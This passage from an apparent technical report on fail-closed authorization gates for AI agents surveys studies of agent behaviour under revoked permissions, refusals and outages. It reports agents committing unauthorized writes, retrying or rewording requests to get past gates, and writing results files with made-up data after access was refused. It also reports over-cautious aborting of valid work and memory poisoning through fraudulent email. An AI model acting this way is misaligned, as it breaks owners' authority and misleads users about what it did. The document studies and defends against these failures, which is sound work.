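An agent that knows its permission has changed might not attempt the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this in the service study with five models and three set-ups. In each set-up, every model did 18 tasks under two different mid-task changes to the approval or the facts behind it, for a total of 36 runs. In the first set-up, described earlier, nothing alerted the agent. In the second, the result of its preparation step included a factual notice of the change. In the third, the agent had a tool for checking its permission but had to decide to use it.

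These runs had no check at the sink, so they measure the agents' own restraint. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized write.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
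| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API declined some of its requests under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work. This affected 107 of Fable's 288 runs across the study, and the table counts only runs that the API answered. The API blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample and Fable's rates are not strictly comparable with the other models'.

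The notice nearly eliminated unauthorized writes for GPT, Sonnet and Fable. It did less for Qwen, partly because in 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized runs, it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. A system that can detect that permission has been withdrawn should therefore tell the agent rather than wait for it to ask. The system still needs a gate, because the owner can withdraw permission after the agent last checks.

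A model that obeys warnings may also stop when nothing is wrong. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed each model the result of a validity check and let it choose only between committing and aborting. GPT committed 4 of the 215 writes flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, saying that it needed to check again. Sonnet and Gemma committed no flagged writes and fewer than half of the valid ones. Qwen committed nearly all writes, flagged or not. The test did not allow rechecking, so it probably exaggerates how often a cautious model would give up on real work.

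### Finding a permitted way to continue

The service study also ran the same changes with a gate at the sink. Of the 108 runs per model in which something changed, 66 left no permitted way to finish, so the agent should have stopped. In the other 42, it could recover by getting current information, completing an unfinished step or correcting the request. GPT recovered in 30 of the 42, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In Fable's other 13 runs, the API declined a request, so Fable recovered every time it got an answer.

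Some of the runs included a notice or a status tool that let an agent change course before the gate refused anything, so these figures do not isolate the response to a refusal. Sonnet never completed a task with an unauthorized write after a notice, but it recovered in fewer than half of these cases, which suggests that a model can stop reliably and still be poor at finding another way to complete the task.

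Models can respond differently to the same refusal. In the earlier LangChain case, where sending two ticket changes together invalidated the approval for the second, GPT and Gemma read the ticket again after the refusal and made the change under a new approval. Fable resubmitted the change and obtained a new approval. Sonnet read the ticket and stopped. Qwen again sent its changes together and never completed the second one.

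The most encouraging results come from the earlier test with approvals stored in Git, because there the agent had a clear alternative. Using the OpenHands development kit, the models fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested and published their code. The release instructions named a command for checking approval and told the agent to publish to staging, which had a separate approval, if it lost approval for production. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did two tasks twice under every condition, for a total of 12 runs per condition.

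| Condition | Production | Staging only | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in force, gate checks it | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval withdrawn without notice, no check | 12, all unauthorized | 0 | 0 |
| Approval withdrawn without notice, gate checks it | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Approval withdrawn with notice, gate checks it | 0 | 12 | 0 |

In the third row, no agent checked its approval before first trying to publish to production. The refusal led 11 of them to use staging instead. All the code these three models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorized releases, so testing could not have revealed the problem.

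The instructions included the alternative, so these runs show only that three capable models can follow a fallback plan, not that they would find a suitable one themselves. Gemma and Qwen published in only 2 of their 32 runs. Most of their other runs ended in an error or at the step limit, even when the approval was in force, and provide little evidence of how those models handle a refusal.

### Repeated attempts and false reports

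Other tests gave agents no such alternative. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran coding agents behind a gate that returned a "blocked by gate" error on forbidden routes. It reports that in the 15 runs where the gate blocked the path the agent needed, the agent always stopped and said so. Across all the tests, agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 steps, all five with the same combination of agent and model (OpenCode with DeepSeek). In one of those cases, the agent sent seven requests before reporting that it needed confirmation. Whether one agent used a token it had found depended on its rules file, which is a good reason to keep stray tokens out of reach.

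Agents were more persistent in *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under strict security settings derived from NIST guidance. About a third of the 2,051 trials involved at least one blocked action. Agents were refused an average of 10.5 times in trials with a network block, compared with 1.4 times in trials where they lacked a system privilege. Some of the network refusals may come from automatic retries by tools such as package installers rather than the agent's own attempts. Failing trials had more blocked actions than passing ones, which could be because agents wasted effort on those actions, but could equally be because the tasks were harder.

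An agent can also stop trying and hide the failure. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked a coding agent to fetch data and write a results file, then had the data service refuse access. With Qwen3-8B, the agent reported the problem in four of six runs and wrote a results file with made-up data in two. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it reported the problem in three of six runs and made up data in three. Woo and colleagues then added a note after the error, saying that retrying or changing the arguments would not help and that the agent should tell the user what had happened. In all 12 runs with the note, the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file. The difference is large, but this was a small test of one agent.

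Some newer models may be harder to influence in this way. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested refusals from a search tool when its sources could not answer the question. On average, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 84% of the time after a refusal, up from 24% without one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3% of the time. Answering after a search tool refuses does not bypass a gate, because the refusal does not block the agent from writing an answer. An agent could likewise claim that a refused write succeeded, so users should rely on the sink's records to confirm writes.

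*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. By its standard, if a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent should report the failure and say it cannot complete the task. The agent fails if it invents the missing information or presents a workaround as a finished result.

### Refusals during an outage

In Santos-Grueiro's studies, the gate refused writes because permission had changed or no longer matched the request. None of the refusals happened because an issuer was down. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a robot design that fails closed by default, likewise leaves crashes of its governance layer to future work. No published test seems to cover how agents behave when a gate refuses writes because it cannot get a verdict.

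Tests of other failures suggest that agents may give up too soon. Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error from a read-only tool, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six did so in at most 37% of cases. An agent that reaches a rate limit should also try again, after waiting. In an experiment with five OpenAI models, discussed below, agents told only that they had reached the limit recovered 5% of the time.

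Retrying after a timeout risks duplicating the write unless the agent reuses the original request's identifier, often called an *idempotency key*. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT models a valid key and an extra one. When the prompt labeled the extra key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The tasks were synthetic, but a slightly misleading label could lead a weaker model to make a duplicate payment.

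The agent's software can handle retries for some outages. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that lost the service that runs their commands. It allowed at most three attempts, with waits of one and two seconds, and never automatically repeated an edit that might already have taken effect. After a brief interruption, the agents recovered in all 102 runs even without automatic retries. When the service disappeared late in a task, the retries did not help, and in 101 runs no command succeeded after the first one. Waits this short would not outlast a ten-minute issuer outage, so an agent would do better to save the write as a draft and work on something else.

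A larger model may be no better at handling failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of one open model in three agent frameworks. When tools failed, the larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal performance as the smaller one. The results suggest that the framework's error handling matters more than model size, though they cover only one pair of models.

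### What should a refusal say?

A refusal should give its reason, say whether a retry could help, and name any permitted alternative. The evidence for giving a reason is positive but modest. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. One said only that the gate had not carried out the call. The other named the broken rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With reasons and hints, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Many of the refused actions could never have become permissible, so the low share later carried out is not necessarily a failure.

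*KAIJU* (2026) argues against telling an agent why its write was refused. An agent that learns which pattern in its delete command triggered the refusal can reword the command to avoid that pattern, so KAIJU's gate returns only a generic error. This concern is justified for gates that look for suspicious text, but it matters much less for gates that require a signed token, because an agent that knows the token is missing still cannot forge one. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested detailed refusals on 70 attack cases with one model. No attack succeeded, agents completed the user's task in half of the cases, and they triggered fewer repeated refusals than when refusals were generic or silent. An attacker who deliberately probed the rules might do better.

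Any next step suggested in a refusal message must be something the agent can do. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models that could act only by calling a server's tools. When their login had expired, the models recovered 82% of the time if the error message gave only the cause, but 45% of the time if it also told them to run a terminal command, which they could not do. The largest model, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 75% to 6%. It often left the repair to the user, although it had a login tool that would have fixed the problem.

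| Problem | Message after the cause | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | Nothing | 0% |
| Missing permission | "Please re-authorize to continue." | 28% |
| Missing permission | Call the named login tool | 53% |
| Rate limit | "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | Wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

In this experiment, agents were allowed to regain access by logging in again. But when a gate refuses a write because the owner withdrew approval, its message should name a tool for requesting new approval or tell the agent to stop, rather than direct it to a credential. The table counts stopping when a message gives no way forward as a failure, but this would often be correct when a gate refuses a write.

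Agents in the same experiment also followed wrong suggestions when these named a tool they had. An attacker who can forge a refusal could use this to steer an agent towards another harmful write. The gate therefore has to check the suggested alternative like any other write, as it did with staging in the OpenHands tests.

Two refusals that follow this advice might contain the following:

| Part of the message | The owner withdrew approval | The issuer did not answer |
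|---|---|---|
| Result | Refused before the write | Not checked, and not written |
| Reason | No current approval for production | The approval service timed out |
| Retry | No | After 30 seconds, up to three attempts |
| Next step | Publish to staging, or ask the release owner | Save a draft and continue with other tasks |

Standard HTTP codes also let software distinguish a denial from a temporary failure. The gateway OneCLI returns 403 ("forbidden") when someone denies a request. If the gateway restarts while a request is waiting for approval, it returns a different code, because nobody has made a decision, and tells the agent to retry after one second. The API documentation of HeroUI, a software vendor, says clients should not automatically retry a 403. If the API fails closed because its rate-limit storage is down, it returns 503 and tells clients to wait 60 seconds. Cloudflare's error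 pages have separate fields for whether to retry, how long to wait, and whether the website's owner has to act.

IETF's *Evidence Challenge* (2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes a 403 reply that lists the evidence a request still lacks. The reply can include a randomly varied waiting time so that agents do not all retry at the same time. The reply grants no permission and does not guarantee that a corrected request will succeed.

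A clear code could also prevent misunderstandings. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent tried to create a directory with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The system reported that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent mistook this for a denial of permission and gave up.

After some failures, a retry needs new permission. In *NOMOS* (2026), a user confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's request because of a formatting error. The agent silently tried again, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then handed the user over to a human. A message telling the agent to ask the user to confirm again might have prevented the handover.

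### Limiting repeated attempts

A clear refusal message does not stop every agent from sending more faulty requests. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a refusal that listed the fields missing from a request. One model then sent the same faulty request four times, and another sent four different faulty versions. Where the message appears may matter more than its wording. In tests by Woo and colleagues, one Llama model kept calling tools after a permanent error in all 60 cases, even when the error message said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the record of the same failure was followed by a new message in the user's position.

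The gate or the agent's software should therefore limit the number of attempts, as Claude Code does by pausing after repeated blocks. The limit protects the gate from useless traffic, and it can also improve safety when the gate relies on an AI model's judgement. If the model misses 1% of bad requests, an agent that rewords a request ten times has about a 10% chance of getting one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A limit of three attempts reduces this to about 3%. A gate that checks signatures doesn't gain this benefit, because repeating an unauthorized write doesn't make it more likely to pass. The limit should count attempts by action and target, since an agent could otherwise reset the count by changing a word.

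*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets users configure how an agent responds to a refusal. The agent can ask for the missing permission, suggest a way to avoid needing it, or keep retrying while the system grants permissions automatically. *AC4A* describes the last option as suitable only for experiments or where an audit record is protection enough. A gate that protects a production database would, in effect, approve whatever the agent asked for if it used this option.

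## What does a fail-closed gate not protect against?

A fail-closed gate does not stop a harmful write that somebody has approved, and it does not control what an agent reveals while reading. It stops unapproved writes only under conditions that operators have to maintain.

### What the proofs assume

The strongest safety result comes from Santos-Grueiro's proofs for commit-time authorization (CTA), the rule that every write needs one complete, current justification when it commits. The main theorem establishes that, across a whole run of the system, every write in the commit log had a valid justification when it became permanent, even if owners withdrew approvals or other programs changed the data between writes.

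This much follows if every write passes through the sink and if the check and the write are a single step. Showing that the owner actually permitted the write also requires a complete policy and honest issuers. Santos-Grueiro's model contains counterexamples for all four assumptions, and the table gives an everyday version of each.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every write passes through the sink | A script with its own database password closes ticket 42, and no check runs |
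| The check and the write are one step | The check passes, the owner withdraws approval, and the sink makes the write anyway |
| The policy covers every relevant fact | The owner forbids deployments over a holiday, but nobody put that in the policy, so a holiday deployment passes |
| Issuers are honest | An issuer attaches version 8 of a ticket to an approval given for version 7, so an outdated approval looks current |

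An issuer can break the last assumption without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by using the same identifier for two justifications. Neither of Santos-Grueiro's two prototypes with a separate approval service fully meets this assumption. In one, the ticket version in the evidence comes from what the agent observed instead of from the approval record. The tests set the two versions to match, but the strongest part of the theorem still does not cover either prototype.

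The proofs also assume that version numbers never go backwards. Suppose an owner approves closing a ticket at version 8. The company then restores version 7 from a backup, and a customer adds a complaint, which creates a new version 8. The old approval matches the new number, although the owner never saw the complaint. A hash of the ticket's contents would reveal the difference.

A complete policy is the hardest of these conditions to confirm. An operator can look for a bypass by trying the agent's credentials directly on the sink, but no test can show that the policy's author thought of every fact that matters.

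### What "machine-checked" covers

The Lean project has 139 theorems, of which 31 are statements from the paper, 20 are counterexamples and 88 are supporting results. Lean verified every step from the stated definitions and assumptions to the conclusions, which rules out errors that human reviewers often miss, such as a forgotten case. But Lean cannot confirm that the definitions describe a real system.

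The experiments ran on services written in Python, and no proof shows that those services behave as the model does. In the model, evidence carries a label that marks it as authentic. The Python code has to verify a signature, look up the right record and lock the right data, and a bug in any of these steps could let an unauthorized write through without contradicting the theorem. The model also leaves out crash recovery and policy changes. It assumes that the sink never discards a used nonce, an assumption an operator could break by deleting old nonces to save space.

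Santos-Grueiro also altered the part of the gate that looks up current facts so that it reported outdated evidence as current. The gate's first check then passed in all three test systems, and every write that went through was unauthorized.

### When the check gives the wrong answer

Failing closed matters only when a check returns no verdict, so it could not have helped in that test, where the check ran and returned a yes.

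Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous writes in a year. The check is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and it wrongly allows 10% of the dangerous writes it examines. About 1 of the 1,000 arrives during an outage, and the check lets through about 100 of the rest. A gate that fails open admits about 101 dangerous writes, and a gate that fails closed admits about 100. In this example, improving the check would help far more than failing closed. Failing closed matters much more if an attacker can cause outages, because a gate that fails open might then admit all 1,000.

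A gate that verifies signed tokens makes few such mistakes itself, but the person who approves the write can make them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often that happens. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but they weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

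The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

A gate that relied on these testers would have received valid approvals for 910 dangerous commands. Adding the testers to auto mode would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers might have done better with fewer prompts, since they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

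Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The article doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits make the 89% hard to generalize. The testers' low score is more informative, because the planted commands were meant to be obvious.

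Two other results on the same page support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. The safety company Apollo Research also wrote synthetic attacks against the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

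Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That may be sensible despite the testers' score, if such reviews are rare and cover something substantial. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections will reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans.

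### What an agent reveals by reading

A gate on writes does not check read-only requests, which can still reveal private information to whoever receives them. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save time by sending requests before they know whether they will need the answers. In the paper's example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenant law but also searches for available apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. It uses only the tenant law in its answer, but the other services have already logged the requests they received, which hint at money troubles the user never mentioned.

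Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that nothing the system does at commit can erase a request that an outsider has already recorded. They also conclude that limiting the agent to read-only tools prevents it from changing the data but does not protect the user from disclosure.

In a test on 30 hand-written tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an observer who tried to identify a sensitive topic from the requests that reached outside services.

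| Protection | Topic identified |
|---|---|
| No early requests | 44% |
| Early requests, no protection | 97% |
| Early requests with read-only tools, an approved list of tools, or cleaning the record afterwards | 97% |
| Early requests with sensitive wording made generic before sending | 53% |
| Early requests answered by an internal substitute | 42% |

The tasks were artificial, so the percentages do not measure how much real agents leak. But the experiment supports checking for disclosure at the point where a request leaves the system. Such a check can also fail closed. The one Mohammadi and colleagues built delays or blocks any request that lacks a sensitivity label.

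Checking every read would be slow, and *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) argues that many reads need no check. It sorts 69 tools from a standard security test into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. Its auditor lets the 44 through, on the grounds that a malicious read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. It still checks the web tool, because a page's address can carry data out. This fits the results on early requests, which went to outside services. However, the approach relies on a later check to recognize what the agent is sending.

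### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Recognizing it can be difficult. Suppose an agent may read a confidential salary file, write summaries, and email an outside accountant. If it summarizes the salary file and emails the summary, each step is permitted but the result is a leak. A reviewer who checks only the recipient will approve the email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore tracks where the contents of each file came from. If an agent makes a new file *z′* from files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the record of its origins, *L*, must satisfy

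*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, so the summary stays linked to the salary file and the gate can refuse the email. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found such combinations harder to police than single calls. Without the rules that link data sources to destinations, one version of the system still judged single calls correctly but failed on forbidden combinations.

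A gate that checks each write separately can also allow writes that together exceed a limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 each in one day stay within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. In the earlier example of two agents sharing a budget, both checks ran before either agent had spent anything. Here the purchases happen one after another, but no check adds them up.

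In one example from insurance, a company requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, and the company automatically issues a quote for an account with $285,000 in losses. Running the check last would fix this.

It would not fix the other example, in which an account with three or more irregularities must go to a senior reviewer. The software finds four. One step corrects an address, another removes an apparent duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy too small to matter. The final check receives a count of one and routes the account normally. Each step stayed within its authority, but together they decided who would review the account, which none had the authority to do. To prevent this, the final check must recount the irregularities from the original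 documents.

Kurady and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate check on each step cannot detect such violations, because the step does not contain the necessary information. That is true of a check that receives only the current step. But a CTA policy could list the day's spending, or the original number of irregularities, as a fact that the permission depends on, so the gap is in the policy rather than the gate. The insurance cases are illustrations and do not show how often companies leave such gaps.

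Even a full record of one run may not be enough to detect these failures, which *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines over sets of runs as well as single ones. Suppose an agent writes a job reference and also has access to the employee's medical file. If a different medical file would have led to a different reference, the reference reveals something about the employee's health, even if it never mentions illness. Detecting this requires comparing two runs, which a gate that examines one write cannot do.

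### False memories

Stored agent memory is the hardest case, because a memory can be false even though the agent had permission to save it. Suppose an agent that is allowed to keep notes on suppliers saves new bank details from a fraudulent email. Weeks later, it requests payment of a genuine invoice using those details. The owner approves the payment, the token matches it exactly, and the gate lets it through. A stricter token check would not help, because the bank details in the agent's notes were wrong before anyone requested the payment.

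Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents whose stored data affects what they do later. They classify failures by the stage at which bad data enters or takes effect, and by the rule that the failure breaks. In simplified form:

| Stage | Failure | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Untrusted text becomes trusted memory | Memories keep a record of their source, and only current authority lets them influence actions |
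| Summarizing | A summary loses details needed later | Memories keep a record of their source |
| Retrieving and acting | A stored memory distracts the agent or takes control of its actions | Authority must be current, and a memory stays within its original purpose |
| Updating | An old preference or permission stays in force | Authority must be current |
| Forgetting and auditing | Copies survive a deletion, or nobody can trace the effects of a bad memory | Deletion reaches every copy, and actions stay traceable to memories |
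| Sharing | Bad data spreads to other agents | A memory stays within its original purpose |
| Recovering | A restored agent repeats an action | Actions stay traceable to memories |

A gate on memory writes can help at the first stage. Ding and colleagues recommend quarantining each new memory and releasing it for use only after checking its source and authority. The bank details would stay in quarantine until someone confirmed them with the supplier. The gate fails closed because new memories stay in quarantine if the checking service is down. But a trustworthy source can still be wrong, so this check reduces false memories without eliminating them.

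Asking the user to approve each memory would be impractical. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created on its own. Deleting a false memory later is also unreliable, because copies may survive in summaries, search indexes and other agents' notes. Tracking where memories came from would help find those copies, but they can't be traced through a summary that omits its sources.

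Researchers have studied controlling stored data much less than writing and retrieving it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving data and 200 with writing it. Only 88 deal with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means reversing decisions that bad data influenced. 72 works address what authority a stored item has to influence an action. None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted data succeeds or what resources it takes.

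These categories overlap, and Ding and colleagues describe the numbers as rough estimates for the works they collected, not a census of the field. Their targeted searches for governance work raised its share of the collection from about a sixth to a third, so the imbalance does not seem to come from neglecting the topic in the search. A second coder labelled 236 of the works and agreed reasonably well with the original labels, with agreement scores of 0.82 for the stages and 0.74 for properties such as authority.

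### Does a strict gate make people careless?

Critics can object that a strict gate may leave administrators relying on protection they no longer have. Staff who trust the gate may stop reviewing what agents do, and teams that find it annoying may create exemptions until it protects very little.

There is good evidence that people create exemptions. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These figures concern prompts that interrupt a developer, not a gate that checks tokens, and Anthropic cites them to promote auto mode. A gate that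 rarely interrupts anyone would probably create less pressure to add exemptions. The evidence that gates make people complacent is weaker. The testers' falling refusal rate shows that people tire of prompts, not that they trust a gate too much.

The best reply is that an operator can list and count exemptions, as Anthropic did. A warning in a prompt leaves no record when an agent ignores it, whereas a gate can record who created an exemption, what it covers, when it expires and how many writes have used it. The operator can then remove exemptions that are too broad. Auto mode similarly suspends rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

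The gate's records cover only the exempt writes that go through the gate. To find the others, the operator has to compare those records with the sink's. Suppose a database records 10,000 writes in a month, of which 9,300 match a token and 650 used a listed exemption. The remaining 50 reached the database by a route that nobody listed. The total number of exempt writes can also be misleading, because those 650 might be harmless log entries or might include every deletion of customer data. The operator should therefore count exemptions separately for each class of write, and include the use of break-glass access.
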